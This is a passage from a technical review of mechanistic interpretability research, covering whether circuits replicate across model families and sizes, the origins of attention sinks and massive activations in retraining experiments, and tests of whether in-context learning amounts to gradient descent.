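*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared three families on a task that every model could do almost perfectly. The prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Swapping the two numbers reversed the answer, giving the pairs of prompts needed for activation patching.

In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 stood out. Restoring one head's output closed 37% of the gap between the two runs, and restoring the other's closed 20%. Both heads received information from a head in layer 20. One was the main contributor to a neuron that favours "Yes", and the other to a neuron that favours "No".

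To see where the answer first appears, Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In Qwen2.5-3B, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before layer 24 and separated after it. The other Qwen models behaved similarly. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the prompts began to separate before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the strongest heads in these two models pass on an existing signal, and that the computation is spread over more components.

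| Model | Accuracy | Three highest head scores | Layer of strongest head | Answers separate earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 17 of 28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 24 of 36 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 22 of 36 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 18 of 28 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 15 of 32 | Yes, from layer 13 |
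| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | 25 of 42 | Partly, from layer 18 |

The head scores support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head leads the next by more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. For Llama, the contrast depends on the plots, which show only the first two directions. They can miss a difference between "Yes" and "No" in Qwen's stream if it is small compared with the variation that the digits cause. Linear probes at every layer of all six models would be a fairer comparison.

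Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because they found no clear set of heads to start from in Llama or Gemma. They acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have circuits too diffuse for their methods to find. The difference between families may also come partly from size or instruction tuning, since the Llama and Gemma models were the two largest in the study and both were instruction-tuned. Within Qwen, too, the largest model had the weakest leading head. The study used a single training run of each model, so it cannot show how much two Llamas trained with different seeds would differ.

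The study shows that near-identical accuracy is a poor reason to expect the same layout of components. In all six models, patching the leading digit of either number changed the output, as it should if the models compare the most significant digits. This more general claim carried over to every family in the study, unlike the claim that one or two late heads write the answer.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

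Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether the activations of a variant of model A are more like those of another variant of A or those of a variant of model B. Activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other.

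If A and B use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally common. Let *p* be the share of comparisons in which a model's variant is closer to its own sibling. The score is

1 − |2*p* − 1|

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the sibling always wins.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers with known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They made 100 models for each of six algorithms, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them. All the models were at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

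Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between them was only 0.13, which means the sibling won about 94% of the time. They interpret this as agreeing with earlier studies that found one circuit shared by the GPT-2 models and a different one shared by the Pythia models.

The high scores within Pythia are good evidence that the method can detect a shared algorithm in models of different sizes. The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training text, tokenizer and position encoding, any of which could change the activations without changing the algorithm. A useful control would be a pair of families that other evidence suggests share an algorithm. If they also scored near 0.13, the method would be detecting differences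 between families rather than between algorithms.

Whether a finding repeats across models also depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. GPT-2 and Pythia both have heads that copy the right name and heads that redirect attention away from the wrong one, so a coarse description fits both models, but a description that includes the effect of the suppressing heads does not fit both.

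### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If circuits persist across sizes, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger model's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this within Llama 3 and within Qwen2.5. They scored the importance of every attention head and feed-forward block in the smaller model, then learned a matrix that converts those scores into scores for the larger model's components. They trained the matrix so that keeping the high-scoring components would preserve the larger model's output.

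In the strictest version, they learned the matrix on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. They graded each predicted circuit by how much performance it recovered, averaged over different circuit sizes. Circuits predicted for Llama 3B from Llama 1B had an average grade of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for circuits predicted with an untrained random matrix.

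As a control, Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's importance scores before applying the matrix. On four of the six tasks, the grade fell to between 0.25 and 0.28. On easy science questions, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so most of the advantage on that task did not depend on which components mattered in the small model.

For other pairs of models, they report the predicted circuit's grade as a percentage of the direct circuit's. A random matrix would also get a positive percentage by this measure, so the last column below subtracts the random grade from both grades before dividing. The figures are for multiple-choice questions and use the best of the training settings tried.

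| From → to | Random | Predicted | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

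The one complete success came where the direct method did worst, so the standard was easy to reach. In Qwen, the small model's circuit contributed little on this task. The method predicts which components matter, and Tigges and colleagues found that components can change while the algorithm stays the same, so this result doesn't mean that Qwen's algorithm changes with size. Shao and colleagues did not try to transfer a circuit from one family to another.

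### Running one method on six families

Published circuits can differ because the methods used to find them differ, as Li and Subramani showed by comparing two ranking techniques. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* by running the same software on one model each from GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. The models had 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the tasks were indirect object identification and choosing a later year.

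The software found circuits in all twelve cases, and each scored at least 0.91 on patching. When the researchers kept only the circuit and set everything else to zero, the scores for indirect object identification ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. Someone who used only patching would conclude that the method worked equally well in all six families, while someone who used only the second measure would conclude that it failed in Gemma.

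Each circuit kept 70% of the model's heads and feed-forward blocks, which makes some of the results less striking. When Seth and colleagues repeated the search with different example texts, the circuits for a given model overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on the measure that Li and Subramani used, but two random selections of 70% would overlap by about 0.54. The repeats used the same trained model, so they don't show whether the circuits would hold across training seeds. The study shows that one search method works in six families, which is a precondition for comparing mechanisms, but it did not test whether the six circuits carry out the same steps.

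A functional claim can extend even to models without attention heads. Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that found mechanistic similarities between transformers and Mamba, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. Researchers can't look for the same head in the same layer of both models, but they can still ask whether both do the job of an induction head.

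### What researchers test and whether anyone reruns it

Researchers often choose models based on the available tools. According to Shao and colleagues, most direct searches for circuits use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, with the notable exception of a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Models trained from several seeds are even scarcer, since few developers release more than one training run of a model. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for researchers who need open training records.

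Researchers also often test methods first on a single model. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues contains thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms. They have tested six in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the other seven only on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Most of the evidence about which sparse autoencoder variants work best comes from Llama and Gemma, and Barez and colleagues consider it unestablished whether that evidence generalizes across families. Those two families are convenient to study again because ready-made autoencoders exist for several of their models.

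Barez and colleagues also report that two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same language model's activations often share fewer than half of their features, although the frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur. If a feature appears in Gemma but not in Llama, a researcher should therefore first check whether it reappears in a second autoencoder for Gemma.

A result should be reproducible on the original model before anyone tests it on another. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability projects and checks their code, data and conclusions. They applied it to 30 projects, of which ten were code repositories that people had published with their papers and twenty were produced by AI research agents. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

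That figure combines human and AI projects, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the evaluator's runs. The checks also included minor matters such as redundant code. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of published findings that are wrong. Some of the problems were serious. One published repository lacked the code for the probing and robustness experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. In an AI agent's replication of a circuit study, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on rerunning because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undocumented restriction.

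Human experts who did the same checks needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories, which took the agent about an hour. The time needed to rerun code is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a result unchecked. Testing a finding on a new model requires more judgement than rerunning code. Bai and colleagues report that their agent sometimes checked only whether early layers had the same general function in the new model, which the human experts considered too weak a test.

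### Families with common origins

Suppose a prediction holds in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Three families count as three independent tests only if they have no common reason to agree other than the truth of the theory, and they have several:

- Developers copy successful designs, so the blocks of Llama 3 and Qwen3 differ in little besides QK-Norm.
- Their training sets draw on much of the same public web text, reference works and code.
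- Some models learn from other models' outputs, a practice called distillation, or start from another model's weights, as DeepSeek's R1-Qwen models did.

Sizes within a family can be related in the same way. Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the pruned models on the outputs of larger Llamas. Shao and colleagues got their best result between these two models, so their shared origin may have helped.

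When model families share origins, each further success is weaker evidence for a theory. If a false theory passes a test in only one family out of five, two independent successes multiply the odds that a theory is true by 25, as in the earlier example. But suppose Llama and Qwen usually share whatever makes a false theory pass, so that a false theory that passes in Llama also passes in Qwen four times out of five. The second success then multiplies the odds by only 1.25 instead of 5, for a total of 6.25.

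The same problem affects averages, such as the average depth at which a mechanism appears. If measurements from *n* models all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as an average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For twelve models with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.8. A hundred such models would be worth just under 2.

How much this matters depends on which models the claim is about. Researchers can learn a lot about the internals of next year's popular open models by studying this year's, because they will probably share designs and training text too. To attribute a result to the transformer architecture, however, they need models that differ in everything else. Trott points out that interpretability researchers rarely specify which population of models they mean, and that existing models are not a representative sample of possible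 ones because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes.

### What a more varied sample would contain

A better sample would include several seeds of at least one model, to show how much a result varies when only the seed changes. It would also include at least two sizes from each family, preferably overlapping between families, so that an effect of size is not mistaken for a difference between families, as may have happened in the number-comparison study. No model in the sample would be a distilled or retrained version of another.

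Researchers should choose model families that differ in the features relevant to the theory. If a prediction is about how models track word order, they should test it on GPT-2, which has learned positions, and on models with rotary encoding. If it depends on the norm of the residual stream, they should test it on both OLMo 2, which normalizes after each block, and Llama, which normalizes before it. To test whether models agree because they were all trained on English web text, researchers need a model trained mainly on something else, such as another language or computer code. A further Llama-like model trained on English web pages would add much less evidence.

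Trott hopes for a classification of models, like an evolutionary tree, that would predict which pairs share a mechanism and on which axes. Researchers can already make such predictions on a small scale. For instance, Busigin and Pinter's explanation implies that a new model with learned absolute positions should reassemble split words later than a rotary model of similar size. Predicting such a difference before measuring it is riskier than predicting only that every family will be the same, because shared designs and data can make families alike even if the theory is wrong.

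## Retraining models with one design choice changed

Retraining can show whether a regularity found in several model families holds for transformers in general or only under the recipe those families share. Researchers train two models from scratch with the same data and settings, except for one design choice. If the regularity appears in only one model, it depends on that choice. If it appears in both, it doesn't require that choice, at least when the rest of the recipe stays the same.

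For example, attention sinks and massive activations occur together across the Llama and Qwen families, usually at the first token. Sun and colleagues, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of tokens developed massive activations in that position, but rarely did later in a text. Someone who studied only these families might reasonably conclude that transformers need massive activations to form sinks.

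### From an extreme value to an attention sink

Sun and colleagues traced the process in most detail in Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this map turns almost any first token towards one direction, *s*.

The feed-forward block in the second layer then amplifies whatever lies along *s*. Because SwiGLU multiplies two projections, its output can grow with the square of its input. In the few channels that spike, the output is approximately

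λ(*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the normalized input, *s* has length one and λ is a constant for that channel. In this model *h* has a length of about 64. With an invented λ of 0.5, a token whose cosine with *s* is 0.9 gets an output of about 1,660, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 5. The spiking channels all have nearly the same *s*, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

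Full stops and line breaks can also have extreme activation values, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so behave like a first token. These values stay in the residual stream until a block near the end of the network adds values of the opposite sign.

Normalization turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors. Suppose two of a token's 4,096 channels hold 2,000 and 1,000, and the rest are around 1. RMSNorm reduces the two extreme values to about 57 and 29 and the others to about 0.03. Another token with the same two extreme values but different small ones becomes almost the same vector.

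Keys are linear functions of the normalized vector, so these tokens also have nearly the same key in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this key than to any other, so the token becomes an attention sink.

Attending to a sink usually has little effect because the sink's value vector is small. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the special token that marks the start of the text, which has the smallest value vector, and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

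### Training without the extreme values

Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with about 40 variants. They measured the sink ratio, which is the share of heads that give a single early token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better).

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
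|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization at block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gates that depend on the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
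| Gates with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalization experiments separate large activations from attention sinks. Normalizing each block's output limits how much one block can add to the residual stream, and it reduced the peak activation by 86% while hardly changing the sink ratio. DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each entry separately, so a large entry cannot shrink the others and produce a nearly constant vector, as it does in Llama 2. The DynamicTanh model still had a higher sink ratio than the baseline, so it used the first token as a sink by some other means.

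The last row shows the opposite separation, with fewer sinks and a peak activation ten times as high. This result is less certain because Sun and colleagues measured all sink ratios on 64-token texts, and the model in that row was never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. Its heads may behave differently on longer texts.

Neither phenomenon requires the other, so the two occurred together in Llama and Qwen because of how those models were designed. Large activations don't require feed-forward blocks either. In the model without these blocks, the activations built up gradually over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

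Cutting the head dimension to 8 removed most sinks. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a smaller space has less room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. But the cut also reduced the attention layers' total width to a sixteenth and raised perplexity. When they kept the total width constant by using 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink ratio was 11.0% and perplexity was 10.7. Head dimension therefore affects sinks independently of total width, but reducing it to remove sinks raises perplexity.

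The order of events inside a trained model can't show what that model would have learned under another design. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers at which massive activations and attention sinks appear. Massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This suggests that massive activations help create sinks as the model processes text.

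During training, sinks may instead influence massive activations. A sink receives gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, from all the later tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides those gradients by the size of the token's vector, so a large vector keeps them small. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes an experiment in which another group, led by Chen, weakened these gradients directly. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained.

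### Gates in place of sinks

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something, and a sink is a harmless place to attend. An explicit gate can also switch off a head, by multiplying its output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters trained with and without such gates. With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. (The 46.7% is a share of attention, while the sink ratio of 46.0% is a share of heads, so their similarity is a coincidence.) In the 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads reduced it only to 5.95, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Perplexity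 also fell slightly, from 6.18 to 6.13, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where gating added no parameters overall.

Sun and colleagues trained variants with different kinds of gates. Gates with fixed values, or values that depended only on a token's position, left most sinks in place. Gates that depended on the token's original embedding reduced the sink ratio only to 31.1%. Sinks almost disappeared only when each head or channel had a gate that could respond to the current context. This supports the idea that sinks work as switches, because a switch is useful only if it can respond to the text.

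Measurements of a released model are consistent with these experiments. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest residual-stream activation was 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, compared with more than 1,000 in Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-Next also had weaker sinks. The two models differ in other ways, but the retraining experiments make gating a likely cause.

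### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. Too much mixing makes the tokens alike, as in rank collapse, and a head that attends to a sink does almost no mixing.

They prove an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another. The limit adds up all the routes through the network from the changed token to the other, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose every layer has one head and a sink takes 80% of its attention. Leaving out routes that start at the sink, the routes into a token that use attention in three layers have a total weight of 0.2³, or 0.008. Without the sink, the total would be 1. The limit treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also alter them.

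Deeper models and longer texts have more routes, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in both. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with a sink was 46% in the 8B model (32 layers), 73% in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405B model (126 layers), which matches the prediction for depth. The researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.8, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

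The trend has other possible explanations, because larger models are also wider and reach a lower loss. Sun and colleagues found that settings that trained well tended to produce more sinks. At the lowest learning rate they tried, perplexity was 11.8 and the sink ratio was 18.6%. At the best learning rate, perplexity was 10.0 and the sink ratio was 51.5%. Sinks could therefore become more common with size even if they did nothing to prevent over-mixing.

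The evidence on context length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. But in the 7-billion-parameter models, increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. Computing the loss only at distant positions, where over-mixing should be worst, greatly reduced the sink ratio.

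Sun and colleagues conclude that attention sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant text. The two groups used models of very different sizes, and the 64-token measurement makes the long-context result hard to interpret. Measuring sinks at several text lengths in both sets of models would show how much of the disagreement is real.

### Editing a trained model gives a different answer

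Barbero and colleagues also trained a model with a start token in the first position of every text. When they removed that token at test time, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A similar model trained without start tokens had a loss of 2.70 and formed sinks at whatever token came first. The first model had learned to depend on the start token, so the rise in its loss isn't strong evidence that it needs its sink.

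The same distinction applies to a theory that links massive activations to compression. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix, one row per token. In the middle layers of many models, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the matrix's total squared size. They prove that this direction's share is at least

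(*c* + α) / (*c* + 1)

where *c* is the first token's squared length divided by the total squared length of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with it. If the first token has length 1,000 and a hundred others have length 10, then *c* is 100 and the share is at least 0.99, even if α is zero.

This result would also hold for a random matrix with one row much larger than the rest, so finding it in several families isn't evidence that the models learned a mechanism. The result also doesn't show that the model has compressed the other tokens, because their vectors could still point in many different directions.

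The evidence for the link to sinks is experimental. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation, the compression and the sinks all disappeared. They also report exceptions in which sinks remained after the compression disappeared. Gemma 7B reaches compression differently, since its start token is large from the beginning and the other tokens shrink.

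These results are compatible with the retraining experiments. The heads in a trained Llama have learned to recognize the nearly constant vector that a massive activation produces, so they lose their attention sink when that vector disappears. A model that never develops massive activations can learn to recognize the first token in another way.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations emerge in one layer and that sinks result from them. They found this layer between layers 2 and 7 in each of ten models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. The layer is consistently early, but "single" may be too strong. Sun and colleagues found two contributing layers in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations emerge in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

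Shi and colleagues also conclude that removing sinks completely is harmful. When they hid the first token's vector from the attention blocks after the emergence layer in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 37.9. The score was 62.2 when they fine-tuned the model with the vector already hidden, so most of the damage came from removing something the model had learned to use. Likewise, adding gates only during fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's scores, although gates improve models that have them from the start of training.

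### Whether harmless removal refutes a function

If a model without sinks performs just as well, sinks may have no function, or another component, such as a gate, may have taken it over. If sinks or massive activations do a necessary job that gates can take over, suppressing them should harm a model without gates much more than one with gates.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues ran relevant experiments on models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. They propose that a model uses extreme values to control the size of the other values. Suppose every entry in a 4,096-dimensional vector is about 1. RMSNorm leaves the entries at about 1, but if one rises to 640, the others shrink to about 0.1. The model can then give the extreme channel a tiny weight after normalization, so that the channel contributes little. In one of their larger models, that weight was as low as 0.004, compared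 with about 1 for most channels.

| Change | Final loss without gated attention | Final loss with gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| Activations capped at 10 | Training failed | 1.960 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 2.216 | 2.041 |

Capping activations at 10 made training fail in the model without gates but did almost no harm in the model with them. Adding a second set of gates after DynamicTanh reduced loss further, to 1.969. This is good evidence that extreme values serve a function that gates can also serve. Sinks may therefore still serve a function, even though removing them from gated models does no harm.

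But it doesn't confirm the over-mixing account in particular, because gates could replace sinks whether the sinks' job is to limit mixing, switch off heads or control the size of vectors. A functional account also can't be refuted if its defenders can answer every harmless removal by saying that something else took over. They need to name the substitute and test it. If gates prevent over-mixing, for example, the effect of changing a word should spread no further through a gated model than through one with sinks, and it should spread further if researchers force the gates open.

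The two sets of retraining experiments gave different results for DynamicTanh. It did no harm in the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the loss considerably in the 2-billion-parameter one. The learning rate may explain this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0043 for their baseline, but their DynamicTanh model without gates trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both designs. If this explanation is right, normalization allows faster training, and a comparison at a low learning rate would not show that benefit. Nobody has tested this explanation by training both designs at both rates in the same model.

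The groups also disagree about GPT-OSS, an open-weight family from OpenAI in which each head can direct attention to a learned option instead of a token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that sinks and massive activations disappear from its real tokens, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found both at the start token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, which could have hidden the sinks because they were strong in some layers and weak in others.

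### One recipe, few seeds and short training

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Sun and colleagues report one result per setting, with no repeated seeds, so small differences such as 46.0% against 44.7% may be noise. The fall in peak activation from 3,818 to 153 is much less likely to be due to chance.

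Seeds affect some details, including which channels hold the largest values. In the released Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues found the largest values in channels 357, 130 and 966, the same three that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* lists for Pythia. Two other seeds of the same model had none of these channels among their top three. A prediction about which channels will spike therefore can't carry over even to the same model trained from a different seed.

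Training length also matters. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio of the 7-billion-parameter baseline from 46.0% to 63.3% and halved its peak activation. The length of the original runs is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 100 billion tokens, but the steps and batch size in its appendix multiply to only 10 billion. Either figure is far below the trillions of tokens used for released models. Training length is less of a concern for the gating result, which held at 3.5 trillion tokens.

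All these experiments also started from similar training recipes. Most used the AdamW optimizer, and removing its weight decay raised the peak massive activation in the 7-billion-parameter model from 3,818 to 12,275. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacked the usual extreme values. Park and colleagues (not the group that studied concept hierarchies) had trained it on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer. A regularity shared by Llama, Qwen and Gemma could therefore come from their optimizer, and comparing architectures would not reveal this.

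Gemma 3 shows why the starting recipe matters. It also normalizes block outputs, yet Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded the peak activation of about 700,000 in its 27B model. Their survey covered values anywhere in the model, so the measurements aren't identical. Output normalization also multiplies each channel by a learned scale, which training can make large. To find out what output normalization does in Gemma, researchers would have to train a model using Gemma's recipe with only that normalization removed.

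## Small-model findings that failed or changed in larger models

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain large models, so they often assume that what they find in a small model also holds in a larger one. This assumption held for the Pythia circuits that Tigges and colleagues followed from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but in several other well-known cases the finding failed or changed. Size was not always the reason. Many of the small models in theoretical work learn a single artificial task, while larger models learn from ordinary text, so they differ in training data as well as size.

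### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. For instance, a language model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention layers do this by carrying out gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights during training.

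Suppose the prompt contains *N* examples, each pairing an input *x*ᵢ with an output *y*ᵢ, and the model has to predict the output for a new input *x*. A simple learner would fit a linear rule, *y* = *Wx*, by reducing its squared error on the examples. If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

*W* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

so the prediction for the new input is

*Wx* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*)

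This is also the formula for a linear attention head, which uses scores directly as weights. The query is *x*, the keys are the *x*ᵢ and the values are the *y*ᵢ. One head can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent exactly, and further layers can carry out more steps.

For example, suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the learning rate is 0.2 and the new input is 3. The attention scores are 3 and 6. The head computes 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30 and multiplies by 0.2/2, which gives 3. One step of gradient descent moves *W* from 0 to 1, which also gives a prediction of 3. A second step would move *W* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

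To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs and a newly drawn linear rule. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, after a correction for rescalings that don't change the output. The researchers suggested that in-context learning in language models arises in a similar way, but expected their linear models to explain only a limited part of it.

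In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They prompted the model with up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic. They then fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples by gradient descent and tested the copies without examples in the prompt. If the two procedures were equivalent, their outputs should match.

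Shen and colleagues found that prompted and fine-tuned models predicted differently. Their ten most likely next tokens overlapped less than the prompted model's did before and after its examples were reordered. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, while prompting reached 69% with far fewer than 512.

The theory of von Oswald and colleagues concerns a small linear model inside the transformer, so fine-tuning the whole network does not quite test it. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, changing only the value matrix of one layer, where the construction puts that model, and found similar gaps. They could not try every subset of weights, so this is good evidence against the most natural version of the theory but not against every version.

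They also gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its predictions varied considerably. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. LLaMA's predictions also varied more than those of models fine-tuned with SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent. GPT-J and Qwen-7B were also more sensitive to order when prompted than when fine-tuned. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent, though a model that approximated gradient descent while also using word order would be sensitive too.

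Their argument from sparsity is weaker. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices are zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But many other sets of weights give the same result as the construction, and a change of coordinates can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries without changing what the model computes.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was about the same in GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, as in LLaMA-7B, so LLaMA's size doesn't seem to be why the theory fails. A more likely reason is that the one-layer models were trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, which rewards this kind of algorithm.

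*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which von Oswald co-wrote, describes the gradient-descent result as applying to "restricted regression settings". Researchers continue to publish similar constructions. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) prove that when a prompt contains a model's earlier answers and their scores, self-attention with suitable weights can imitate REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. For models trained on ordinary text, the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis, as Shen and colleagues concluded in 2023.

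### Induction heads and function vectors

Von Oswald and colleagues also suggested that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. Induction heads were already the leading explanation of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

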